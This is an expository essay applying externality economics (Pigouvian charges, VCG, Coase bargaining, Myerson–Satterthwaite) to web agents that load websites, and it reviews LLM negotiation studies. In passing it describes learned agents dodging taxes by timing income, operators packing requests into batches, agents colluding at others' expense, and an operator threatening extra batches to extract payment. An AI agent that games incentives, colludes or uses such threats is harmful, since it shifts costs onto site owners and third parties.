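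The result assumes that the regulator can't quickly change the number it sets. Weitzman noted that the choice would stop mattering if regulators could adjust continually and producers responded at once, and software can come closer to that than a steelworks can. The result also assumes that the regulator can assign probabilities to the possible costs and harms, as Hill (2024) points out in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*. A regulator may have little basis for doing so with new kinds of agents.

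The price can also be set after the outcome is known. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes that each party pay or receive the difference between its own activity and the average, multiplied by a price that depends on the outcome. Suppose three agents send 2, 3 and 7 batches to a site, and the site slows down enough to set the price at 3. The average is 4, so the lightest user receives 6, the next receives 3 and the heaviest pays 9. The payments always sum to zero, so the site owner receives nothing, and nobody has to reveal what an errand is worth. But the proof assumes so many participants that none of them affects the average. With only three agents, an extra batch also raises the average and so costs its sender 2 instead of 3.

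### Learning the charge

If nobody can work out the right charge in advance, a planner can start with a guess and correct it. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) proposes repeatedly updating each player's charge based on the harm that the player's current behaviour does to others. If the charges settle, each one equals the harm the player does under that charge, which is Pigou's condition. For the banana growers, the tax could settle only at $105.

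The tax might never settle, though. If it jumped straight to $275, output would fall below the best level of 38,000 tons, the harm of the last ton would drop below $105, and the next tax would be too low. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) therefore has the planner change the charges more slowly than the agents learn, and gives conditions under which the process converges. It does not explain how a planner could estimate the harm just by watching what the agents do. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the planner a model of each agent's costs with parameters to fill in, but it still takes the cost to society as given and assumes that every agent responds to a charge in the way best for itself.

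In *LOPT* ("Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax"), Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) train the planner by reinforcement learning. At every step, the planner observes the whole state and all the agents' actions. It then sets a tax rate on each agent's reward and decides what share of the proceeds each agent gets back as an allowance. The planner's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance.

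In the game *Escape Room*, one agent can gain 10 by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Agents trained only on their own reward failed completely, because pulling the lever lowered that reward. With the tax planner, they reached the best possible total in a single step, with both two and three players. The planner taxed the agent that opened the door and rewarded those that pulled the lever. A rival method, in which the agents learn to reward each other, came close but was less stable.

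*Cleanup* is a harder game. Agents earn 1 for each apple they pick and nothing for cleaning up waste, but apples stop growing if waste fills the water supply. With five agents and the tax planner, one agent cleaned full-time, two split their time between cleaning and picking, and two only picked apples. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and paid the cleaner a large allowance.

In theory, the tax doesn't always equal the harm. Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the fall in the group's total reward when that agent departs from the best joint plan while the others follow it. An agent can therefore owe tax just for failing to help. The total also includes the agent's own gain, so the tax can be too small. The fourth web batch harms the site by 3 but lowers the total by only 2. If that batch were worth 2 to the operator, the total would fall by 1, and an operator taxed 1 would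 still send it. In practice, the planner may avoid this problem because it learns from total reward and doesn't have to match the formula.

The planner's bigger limitation is that it needs access to every player's reward. In both games, the designers had already written down those rewards in common units, so the planner could add up the losses. A planner for web agents would need a comparable figure for every site owner.

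Agents can also learn to get around a tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, in which a planner learns an income tax for simulated workers. In a one-step economy where economists know the best tax, the learned tax matched it. In a more complex simulation with four workers, the learned tax produced 8% more total welfare than a tax based on the standard formula, but the more skilled workers learned to avoid tax by timing their income. An operator who pays by the batch could likewise pack more requests into each batch.

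### Asking the parties

The other way to get the figure is to ask the people who know it, but the operator will exaggerate the value of its errand and the site owner will exaggerate the harm. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* removes the incentive to exaggerate. As *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) describes it, everyone reports what each possible outcome is worth to them, a central body picks the outcome with the largest total, and everyone pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others.

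If *v*ⱼ(*x*) is what outcome *x* is worth to party *j* and *x*\* is the chosen outcome, party *i* pays

*t*ᵢ = max over *x* of Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*)

where both sums leave out party *i*. The first sum is the best the others could have done if *i* did not exist, and the second is how they actually do.

Without the cache, truthful reports lead to three batches:

| Party | Best for the other if this party were absent | What the other gets | Charge |
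|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0 (no batches) | −9 | 9 |
| Site owner | 22 (four batches) | 21 | 1 |

The operator pays 9, the full harm to the site. The owner pays 1, because the agent would have sent a fourth batch, worth 1, if the site's losses didn't count. So each party pays the cost it imposes on the other, as the factory and its neighbours would under Coase's double tax. If the cache is a possible outcome, the mechanism chooses the cache and four batches. The operator then pays 4, the cache's cost to the owner, and the owner pays only for the cache.

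Neither party gains by lying, because each ends up with the joint gain minus an amount that its own report can't change. Suppose, again without the cache, that the owner claims a harm of 5 per batch. The central body then allows two batches, and the owner's charge rises to 5 because the operator gets 17 instead of 22. The two batches do a real harm of 6, so the owner loses 11 in total, compared with 10 if it had reported honestly.

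The central body has now collected 10. Giving the operator's 9 to the owner who suffered the harm would reward the owner for exaggerating it. If the owner claimed a harm of 3.9 per batch, the agent would still send three batches, because the third is worth 4, and the owner would receive 11.7 for a harm of 9. Splitting all the money equally also rewards exaggeration, since the same lie raises the total from 10 to 12.7 and the owner gets half of the increase. A refund gives its recipient no reason to lie only if its size doesn't depend on the recipient's own report, and in general no set of such refunds adds up to exactly what the central body collected.

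*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a way to balance the budget by charging each party for the loss its report can be *expected* to cause, calculated from known probabilities for what everyone wants. However, some parties may no longer want to take part.

Even without that change, the owner in the web example may not want to take part. The owner loses 10 under the mechanism, which is better than losing 12 to an unchecked agent that sends four batches, but an owner who could block the agent could stay out and lose nothing.

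The mechanism also takes a lot of computation, because the central body has to work out the best outcome once with everybody and then again without each party in turn. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) uses the mechanism in its analysis of sharing out power cuts, but does not propose it as a practical payment rule, both because of this computation and because the payments may run a deficit that someone would have to cover.

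Software agents may not respond to the incentive as the theory predicts. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions of this type with agents built on each of two language models. One model bid its true value every time, while the other usually bid close to it but gave the exact value in only 3.3% of trials. These small errors never sent the item to the wrong bidder, but they could matter where a slightly wrong report changes the number of batches.

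### What a designer has to know

Any rough penalty between 1 and 4 gives the best result on a site where each batch does harm of 3, so none of these methods can improve on it. The methods become useful when sites differ. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 3 and the agent also visits a large retailer, where a batch does harm of 0.1, and a fragile hobby site, where it does harm of 8. The agent sends three batches to each, but it should have sent four to the retailer and one to the hobby site. This reduces the joint gain by 0.9 at the retailer and by 5 at the hobby site.

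A Pigouvian charge does better only if the designer knows the harm of a batch at each site and, if the harm rises with traffic, something about what the operator gains. Training a tax planner in simulation takes at least as much knowledge, because someone must first put each site's losses into the simulation. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism replaces these measurements with reports from the parties, but the central body must identify both parties, get them to take part, and have somewhere other than those parties to send the money.

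A designer who knows that batches do harm but not how much should probably set the charge low. In the web example, a charge of 0.5 did no worse than no charge, while a charge of 8 reduced the joint gain from 10 to 7. If the main danger is that a fourth batch will crash the server, the designer can cap batches at three without estimating how much harm the crash would do.

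## Bargaining over a side effect

If the operator of a web agent and the site owner made a deal, designers and regulators would not need the measurements that a charge requires. Coase used an example about cattle to work out what such a deal would look like.

### The rancher and the farmer

A rancher keeps steers next to an unfenced farm. The steers stray and destroy part of the crop, which sells for $1 a ton. A fence would cost $9 a year.

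| Steers | Crop lost per year | Loss from the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

If the rancher has to pay for the damage, a third steer adds $3 to the bill. The rancher keeps it only if it brings in at least $3 more than it costs to raise. A rancher who wants four steers builds the fence, because it costs less than paying $10 for the damage.

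If the rancher instead owes nothing for the damage, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year to be rid of the third steer. Turning down $3 costs the rancher as much as paying $3, so the rancher keeps the steer in the same cases as before. Whether the rancher owes damages affects who ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

Bargaining can also change what the farmer does. Coase imagines a plot that yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to farm, for a profit of $2. The cattle destroy $3 worth of the crop and the rancher pays for it, so the farmer still makes $2 and has no reason to stop planting. But the rancher would pay a little under $3 for the farmer to leave the plot empty, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. Leaving the plot empty is the best outcome, but a duty to pay for damage would bring it about only if the two could also make a deal.

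Coase applied the same reasoning to old court cases. In an English case from 1879, a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen of a confectioner who had used noisy machinery there for decades. The doctor won an order to stop the noise, and the judges believed their ruling would determine how people used the neighbourhood. Coase replied that if the machinery added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's, the confectioner could pay the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have offered to pay the confectioner to stop it.

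In another case, a man's chimneys began to smoke after his neighbours built a higher wall and stacked timber on their roof. The appeal judges ruled that the man had caused the smoke himself by lighting fires. Coase thought both sides had caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke. This is why he called harm reciprocal. Likewise, an agent's traffic and the owner's small server can together make a website slow. The law still has to settle who holds the right, because otherwise the parties have nothing to trade.

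We have assumed so far that making a deal costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". Somebody has to find the other party, explain the offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. These are *transaction costs*, and Coase expected them to prevent many worthwhile deals. When they do, the legal rule affects what happens as well as who pays. One firm could then buy out both sides, the government could regulate, or everyone could put up with the harm if each remedy would cost more than it saved. Coase believed that economists overrated regulation, but accepted that it might work better when harm reaches many people, as smoke usually does.

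### A short proof

Coase's article contains no equations, and George Stigler later coined the name "Coase theorem". Deryugina and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem that follows a standard textbook. As before, the first party chooses the amount *h* of an activity and gets a payoff of φ₁(*h*). The second party is harmed by the activity and gets φ₂(*h*). Their joint payoff is largest at *h*\*, but the first party, left alone, would choose a larger amount, *h*ₚ.

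The second party proposes an amount *h* and a payment *T* from the first party to the second. If *T* is negative, the second party pays. Suppose the second party has the right to refuse the activity altogether, so that the first party gets φ₁(0) without a deal. The second party then maximizes

φ₂(*h*) + *T*, provided that φ₁(*h*) − *T* ≥ φ₁(0)

It asks for the largest payment the first party would accept, which is *T* = φ₁(*h*) − φ₁(0). Substituting this into the second party's payoff gives

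φ₂(*h*) + φ₁(*h*) − φ₁(0)

The last term does not depend on *h*, so the second party does best by proposing *h*\*.

If the first party may do as it likes, it gets φ₁(*h*ₚ) without a deal. The same steps now give

φ₂(*h*) + φ₁(*h*) − φ₁(*h*ₚ)

Only the constant has changed, so the second party again proposes *h*\*. The theorem is therefore that bargaining maximizes the joint payoff and that the amount of the activity is the same whoever holds the right.

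The proof assumes more than free negotiation. Each party must know the other's payoffs, or the second party could not work out the largest payment the first would accept. Both must consistently pursue their own payoff. The payment must not change how much either of them cares about the activity. This fails if a hobbyist can afford only 20 to keep an agent away but would want 200 to let it in. People must also not value a right more highly just because they already hold it (the *endowment effect*). Somebody must enforce the deal, and there must be only two parties, since members of a larger group may each leave the others to pay.

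People do reach such bargains in the laboratory. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Deryugina and colleagues describe, one player had the right to choose everybody's payoffs and the others could offer money for a different choice. When everyone knew the payoffs, 89.5% of 114 decisions produced the largest total payoff. The rate was much lower when players had limited information and two of them shared the right. Reviews of later experiments found that people often prefer a fair split to the largest total when little money is at stake, but move toward the largest total as the stakes rise. Time limits and transaction costs make success less likely.

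The theorem is almost impossible to test outside the laboratory. Deryugina and colleagues mention an airline passenger who paid the person in the next seat $150 to use part of it. Both presumably preferred the deal to no deal, but an observer cannot tell whether a better deal existed, or what they would have agreed to if the other passenger had held the right.

### The web agent under both rights

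In the web example, one, two, three and four batches are worth a total of 10, 17, 21 and 22 to the operator, and each batch harms the site by 3. If the agent may send freely and nobody makes a deal, it sends four. The fourth batch adds 1 to the operator's total and harms the site by 3, so the site's owner can pay between 1 and 3 to stop it. The owner would not pay enough to stop the third, which adds 4.

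If the site's owner has the right to refuse all requests, the agent sends nothing without a deal. Three batches are worth 21 to the operator and cause the owner 9 in harm, so the operator pays between 9 and 21 for permission to send them. The operator doesn't buy a fourth, because the owner would want at least 3 for it.

| | Agent may send freely | Site may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Batches without a deal | 4 | 0 |
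| Batches with a deal | 3 | 3 |
| Who pays | Site owner | Operator |
| Payment | 1 to 3 | 9 to 21 |
| Operator ends with | 22 to 24 | 0 to 12 |
| Site owner ends with | −12 to −10 | 0 to 12 |
| Joint gain | 12 | 12 |

The right is worth at least 10 to the operator, even though it doesn't change the number of batches. A site owner who has to pay strangers to leave the server alone is unlikely to be satisfied just because the outcome is efficient.

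A deal can also include the cache, which costs the owner 4 and removes all the harm. If the agent is entitled to send freely, the owner buys the cache even without a deal. If the site is entitled to refuse, the operator can offer a fixed sum between 4 and 22 for all four batches. The owner accepts, then buys the cache to avoid the harm. The joint gain is 18 in both cases.

Small transaction costs can undo the result, making the number of batches depend on who holds the right. Without the cache, a deal that stops the fourth batch adds only 2 to the joint gain. If reaching it costs 3, the parties won't make the deal, and the agent sends four batches. When the site may refuse, a deal adds 12, so it is still worthwhile at that cost.

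The right to send freely also lets the operator make threats. A fifth batch would be worth nothing to the operator but would cost the site 3. By threatening to send it, the operator could demand up to 6 for stopping at three batches. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge a herd for the same reason. He regarded this as a manoeuvre before the agreement, and thought it would not affect the final number of cattle. Here too, the agent would still send three batches, but a site that pays such demands may attract more of them.

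### Learning what to offer

An operator may not know what a fourth batch will bring in until the agent has sent a few. Scheid and colleagues ask whether bargaining still works when both sides must learn their own payoffs. Without payments, the joint shortfall in their two-player model grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With payments, the second player, who bears the effects of the first player's choice, names an action and a payment in each round. The first player receives the payment only if it takes that action.

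Let *v*(*a*) be the first player's average payoff from action *a*. The lowest payment that makes *a* worth choosing is the amount the first player gives up by choosing it:

τ(*a*) = max *v*(*a′*) − *v*(*a*)

where the maximum is over all actions *a′*. For the web agent, this is 22 − 21 = 1 for three batches and 22 − 17 = 5 for two. With three batches, the owner bears a harm of 9 and pays 1, for a total loss of 10. The loss would be 11 with two batches and 12 with four, so three is best for the owner as well as for the two together. Because the payment exactly covers the operator's sacrifice, the owner takes the whole change in joint payoff into account.

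The second player cannot observe *v*, so Scheid and colleagues' procedure, *BELGIC*, finds the payments by binary search. The second player offers a payment halfway between the lowest and highest possible values and keeps it fixed for a long block of rounds. If the first player mostly takes the named action, the next payment is lower. If the first player mostly refuses, the next payment is higher. Each block roughly halves the remaining range. The blocks must be long because the first player is still learning too, and may turn down a good offer to try something else. After repeating this for every action, BELGIC adds a small margin to each payment. It then uses a standard trial-and-error algorithm to find the action that leaves the second player best off after the payment.

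With *K* actions and *T* rounds, the total shortfall in joint payoff grows no faster than

*K* · *T*^(3/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. Since this grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per round tends to zero. It does so slowly, as halving the average takes about sixteen times as many rounds. The guarantee is also very loose. For ten actions and five million rounds, the full formula allows a total shortfall of about four billion, far more than players could lose if their payoffs lay between 0 and 1.

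The procedure did much better than that when Scheid and colleagues simulated two firms for five million rounds. The first firm chose among ten output levels, and its output helped the second firm, so the problem was too little output. Level 5 was best for the first firm alone, and level 8 was best for the two combined. Without payments, a first firm that learns only from its own profit has no reason to leave 5, but with BELGIC its choices converged on 8.

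*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* extends this approach to settings where an action changes later conditions, as when pollution builds up. The shortfall again grows more slowly than time, but learning the payments takes longer. Both results assume that the first player learns to accept any offer that beats its alternatives. A shrewd operator could instead refuse small offers during the search to drive up the price.

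### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) lets reinforcement-learning agents sign a contract before they start. The contract transfers reward between them according to what they do. One agent proposes it, and any other agent can veto it. After signing, the agents can still take any action, but they have to make the payments.

They illustrate the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. The contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel out. These are one player's payoffs:

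| Own choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

Without the contract, defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so both defect and each loses 2. With the contract, cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, and each loses only 1, so both want to sign.

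The payment has to be binding before anyone acts. In an earlier method called *gifting*, agents could give each other reward whenever they liked, but a selfish agent has no reason to give anything once the other agent has done its part. Binding promises without payment can fail too, because an agent won't promise to do an unpleasant job for nothing.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in general, contracts lead to the largest possible total reward in every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if every agent can observe the whole game and a contract can attach large enough payments to any combination of situation and actions. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own policy at any point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

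The proof resembles the one for two parties. The other agents sign only if they get at least what they would get without a contract, so the proposer can keep at most the total reward minus those amounts. Since the proposer cannot change those amounts, it wants the total to be as large as possible, and it can achieve this with a contract that penalizes any departure from the best joint plan.

The experiments tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents. One used *Cleanup*, the game in which apples stop growing when waste fills the water supply. The contract paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed, and the other agents shared the cost. In another, several slow cars approached a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance lost 100 for every time step until it got through, while each car lost only 1. No car would give way without payment, since it would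 lose time and gain nothing. The ambulance could offer a contract that paid each car according to how far behind the ambulance it was at the merge, and charged any car still ahead.

In both games, agents with contracts earned more in total than agents that learned separately or could only give gifts. But ordinary training did poorly in *Cleanup* with four or eight agents, probably because the agents settled on bad contracts before they had learned to respond to good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under random contracts, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, contracts did at least as well in both games as a single controller trained to run all the agents.

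The experiments satisfied most of the Coase theorem's assumptions by design. A unit of reward was worth the same to every agent, and no agent could break a contract because the software changed the agents' rewards directly. The researchers designed the form of each contract, so the agents only had to choose a number, such as the price for a piece of waste. In the web example, the equivalent would be a finished agreement in which the operator and the owner fill in only the price per batch.

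Even in theory, the proposer takes the whole gain and leaves the others no better off than without a contract. When the web agent may send freely, the owner pays 1 to stop the fourth batch if the owner makes the only offer, and 3 if the operator does. Christoffersen and colleagues show that if agents take turns proposing, which might seem fairer, the outcome may no longer be efficient. An agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get if it later rejected someone else's, even if this lowers the total. They suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of the payments, though this may also lower the total.

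### Deals between language-model agents

Some economists expect language-model agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, a forecast that Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Lower transaction costs help only if the agents then make good deals.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation. Each model was told to maximize its own points. In the contract version, each model proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The models then voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect if every player accepted it.

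Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with several other arrangements. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | 2% |
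| Reputation | Partners change, but players see each other's records | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same players meet many times | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | A third party acts for players who delegate to it, following a published plan | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments tied to actions | 80% | Nearly 100% |

In theory, each of these arrangements except the first can support full cooperation among selfish players, but none guarantees it, because rejecting every contract and always defecting is also an equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore show how well the models used each arrangement. Contracts worked partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the game about contributing to a shared pot, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting for each player, whatever the others did.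 In a game about trust, most models achieved this in only 50 to 67% of their proposals.

The gains from contracts varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning off averaged 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to players that defected. An operator or site owner who relies on a weak negotiator may therefore lose much of the benefit of a deal. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation can become collusion when the players ignore its effects on others, so a contract between two agents can itself create an externality.

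The games in *CoopEval* have small sets of payoffs, which the models could read in their instructions. Wyse and colleagues gave agents a longer task. Two copies of the same model had to cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each player started with chips mostly of one colour, so it often needed the other player to give up chips for some of its moves. A player earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. The players could promise to use their chips for each other's later moves, but across six models they did not keep 32% of those promises.

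A contract made the payments automatic. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with a contract that the software turned into code. The rate was 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each move.

Ordinary-language and coded contracts both covered about 2.6 squares on average, but the two players needed help with four in total, so they still had to trade. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades. When they turned down a trade, they usually cited the contract as the reason they didn't need it. They did worse than players with no contract because they treated an incomplete contract as complete.

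On other boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. The stronger player, like an operator whose agent may send freely, had no need to make a deal. Coase's argument implies that the weaker player would have to pay for the stronger player's cooperation. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed better deals and settled for balanced terms, since 49% of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. When contracts could transfer points instead, the terms were often lopsided, and on 39% of these boards only one player was due to receive any points. Most of the models played each board only once, and always against a copy of themselves, so the results do not show how an agent would fare against a stronger negotiator.

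## Why bargains between two parties fail

The proof of the Coase theorem assumes that each party knows the other's payoffs and that somebody enforces their agreement. An operator and a site owner usually have neither that knowledge nor an enforcer. Even if negotiating takes no time or money, they can miss a deal that would leave both better off.

### When each party knows only its own payoff

Suppose an operator wants to send a batch of requests to a site whose owner has the right to refuse it. The batch is worth *v* to the operator and does harm of *c* to the site, so it should go ahead whenever *v* is above *c*. But each party knows only its own figure. The operator can understate *v* in the hope of a lower price, and the owner can exaggerate *c* in the hope of a higher one. If both do this, they will sometimes fail to agree even when *v* is above *c*.

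Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining avoids this. In their model, a buyer and a seller negotiate over one item, which here is permission to send the batch. The two values are independent, each can lie anywhere in a known range, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. No bargaining procedure can then have all of these properties:

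- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
- Nobody else puts in money.
- The deal goes through whenever *v* is above *c*.

The proof's honesty condition doesn't rule out any negotiation in which each party responds to the other in the way that is best for itself, whether through sealed bids, repeated offers or long conversations between language models. A mediator could ask both parties for their values in confidence, then carry out the strategies they would have settled on, with the same result. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because if it did, it would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original negotiation.

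The loss is easiest to work out when *v* and *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A party can always pretend that its position is slightly worse than it is, so the procedure must leave it at least as much as the pretence would bring. After allowing for this, a deal counts as if it were worth only 2*v* − 1 to the operator and cost the owner 2*c*. Over all completed deals, 2*v* − 1 must average at least as much as 2*c*, which is the same as

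average of (*v* − *c*) over completed deals ≥ 1/2

If every worthwhile deal went through, that average would be only 1/3. Some worthwhile deals therefore have to fail, and the loss is smallest if those are the deals with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure completes a deal only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

Let *x* be the gain *v* − *c*. Small gains are more likely than large ones, with a probability density of 1 − *x*. The expected gain is therefore

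∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6 if every gain from 0 to 1 goes through

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64 if only gains from 1/4 to 1 go through

The best procedure completes only 9 of every 16 worthwhile deals, but it still captures about 84% of the possible gain because the deals it misses would have produced small gains.

In a simple game that reaches this limit, the operator and the owner each name a price at the same moment, and they trade at the midpoint if the operator's price is higher. In equilibrium, an owner who would suffer harm *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and an operator who values the batch at *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the harm is 0.4 and the batch is worth 0.6, the owner asks for about 0.52 and the operator offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and they lose a joint gain of 0.2.

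An outsider could ensure that every worthwhile deal happens by paying the parties to be honest, but the subsidy would have to average 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from the deals. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, when the site can refuse, the operator would pay *c* and the owner would receive *v*, so the outsider would have to supply the difference. A profit-seeking platform that controlled the channel would make things worse, because its best policy completes a deal only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2, which loses half of the possible gain.

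Clever negotiation adds less over a fixed price than one might expect. If both sides had to take or leave a fixed price of 1/2, the expected gain would be 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

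Private information also makes the outcome depend on who holds the right. If the agent may send freely, the site has to buy its restraint, and by the same calculation the best procedure stops a batch only if the harm exceeds its value by 1/4. Here is what happens to a batch worth 0.5:

| Harm to the site | Best outcome | Site may refuse | Agent may send freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Sent | Sent | Sent |
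| 0.4 | Sent | Not sent | Sent |
| 0.6 | Not sent | Not sent | Sent |
| 0.9 | Not sent | Not sent | Not sent |

When the two parties' valuations are close, they keep the initial allocation set by law. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found the same bias in a more general version of the model.

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, wrote that some economists think the theorem implies a lot about the proper scope of government, while others consider it a tautology. Private information is a problem for both views. If ignorance of the other side's payoff counts as a transaction cost, the theorem remains true but covers few real disputes; otherwise, it is false. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, still found enough ambiguity to devote part of a long survey to working out a logically valid version.

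The impossibility result doesn't hold in every case. If everybody knows that an errand is worth at least 4 and does at most 3 in harm, a fixed price of 3.5 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and every worthwhile deal goes through at a fixed price of 2. The theorem matters most when the parties don't know whether they should make a deal, as with an agent's last few batches.

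### Giving agents all the information

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing both agents everything avoids the problem. It used ten models, each told to maximize its own gain and playing against copies of itself. In one market, a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In another market, two agents swapped units of two goods over up to eight messages.

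The table gives the gains achieved as a share of the maximum. In the middle column, agents knew their own values but only how the other side's values ranked. In the last column, they knew both sides' exact values.

| Market | Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
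| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Swaps | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swaps | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swaps | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

When agents knew each other's exact values, the auction produced smaller gains for nine of the ten models. The program still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' offers no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80, a seller can supply it for 30, and both know this. The seller may ask for 70 because the buyer can afford it, while the buyer offers 40 because that still covers the seller's cost, so the trade fails. The losses were largest where the potential gains were largest, because buyers and sellers had the most room to push for a better price.

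In the swaps, exact values helped some models find better trades but led others to make counteroffers that took a larger share of a smaller total. With ten goods instead of two, the main difficulty was finding a good swap, and exact values helped nine of the ten models. The agents have some information about each other in both columns, so the table does not show that secrecy would be better.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is about parties with no reason to tell the truth, so full disclosure does not answer it. Erdogan and colleagues achieved full disclosure by supplying the true values themselves. In one negotiation where they did not, a seller whose cost was 22.4 rejected an offer of 25, saying it was below cost. The buyer, who valued the item at 26.6, raised the offer to 26 and got the same answer. They made no deal, although every offer the buyer made would have left both better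 off.

Even when both parties know all the relevant facts, they must agree on how to divide the gain. The proof of the Coase theorem avoids this difficulty by letting one party make a single final offer. Agents that reason the same way can reach efficient but very lopsided deals. In another game, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item for up to six messages. Two copies of Grok 4.7 agreed every time when they knew the exact values, and 80% of the time when they knew only that a profitable price existed. But sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second.

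Another possibility is to give the values to a mediator. When Erdogan and colleagues told a separate copy of the model everything and had it propose a swap, the agents came close to the maximum. In practice, though, the mediator would have to ask the parties for their values. The theorem already covers procedures with that kind of mediator, so the same limit applies.

Agents nearly always reach a deal when both sides know that one is worthwhile. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models bargain over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model faced a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the goods cost 30 to make and sold for 60, so both sides knew there was something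 to gain. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would need 1.25. After Liang and Xu's discount for delay, the agents kept only 66.2% of the gain, but Liang and Xu point out that a round between language models takes seconds.

### Going back on a deal

Suppose the site owner may refuse requests, and the operator promises to pay 10 for four batches if the owner first installs the cache. Once the owner has spent 4 on the cache, the batches do no harm, and the owner would accept any payment above zero for allowing them. The operator can therefore withdraw the promise and offer 1, which the owner accepts, losing 3 overall. An owner who expects this won't install the cache, and the joint gain will be at most 12 instead of 18.

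Economists call this *hold-up*. A binding promise to pay 10 would solve it here, because the owner would then keep the benefit of reducing its own harm. Hold-up is harder to solve when the investment benefits the other side, as with a data feed built for one operator's agent.

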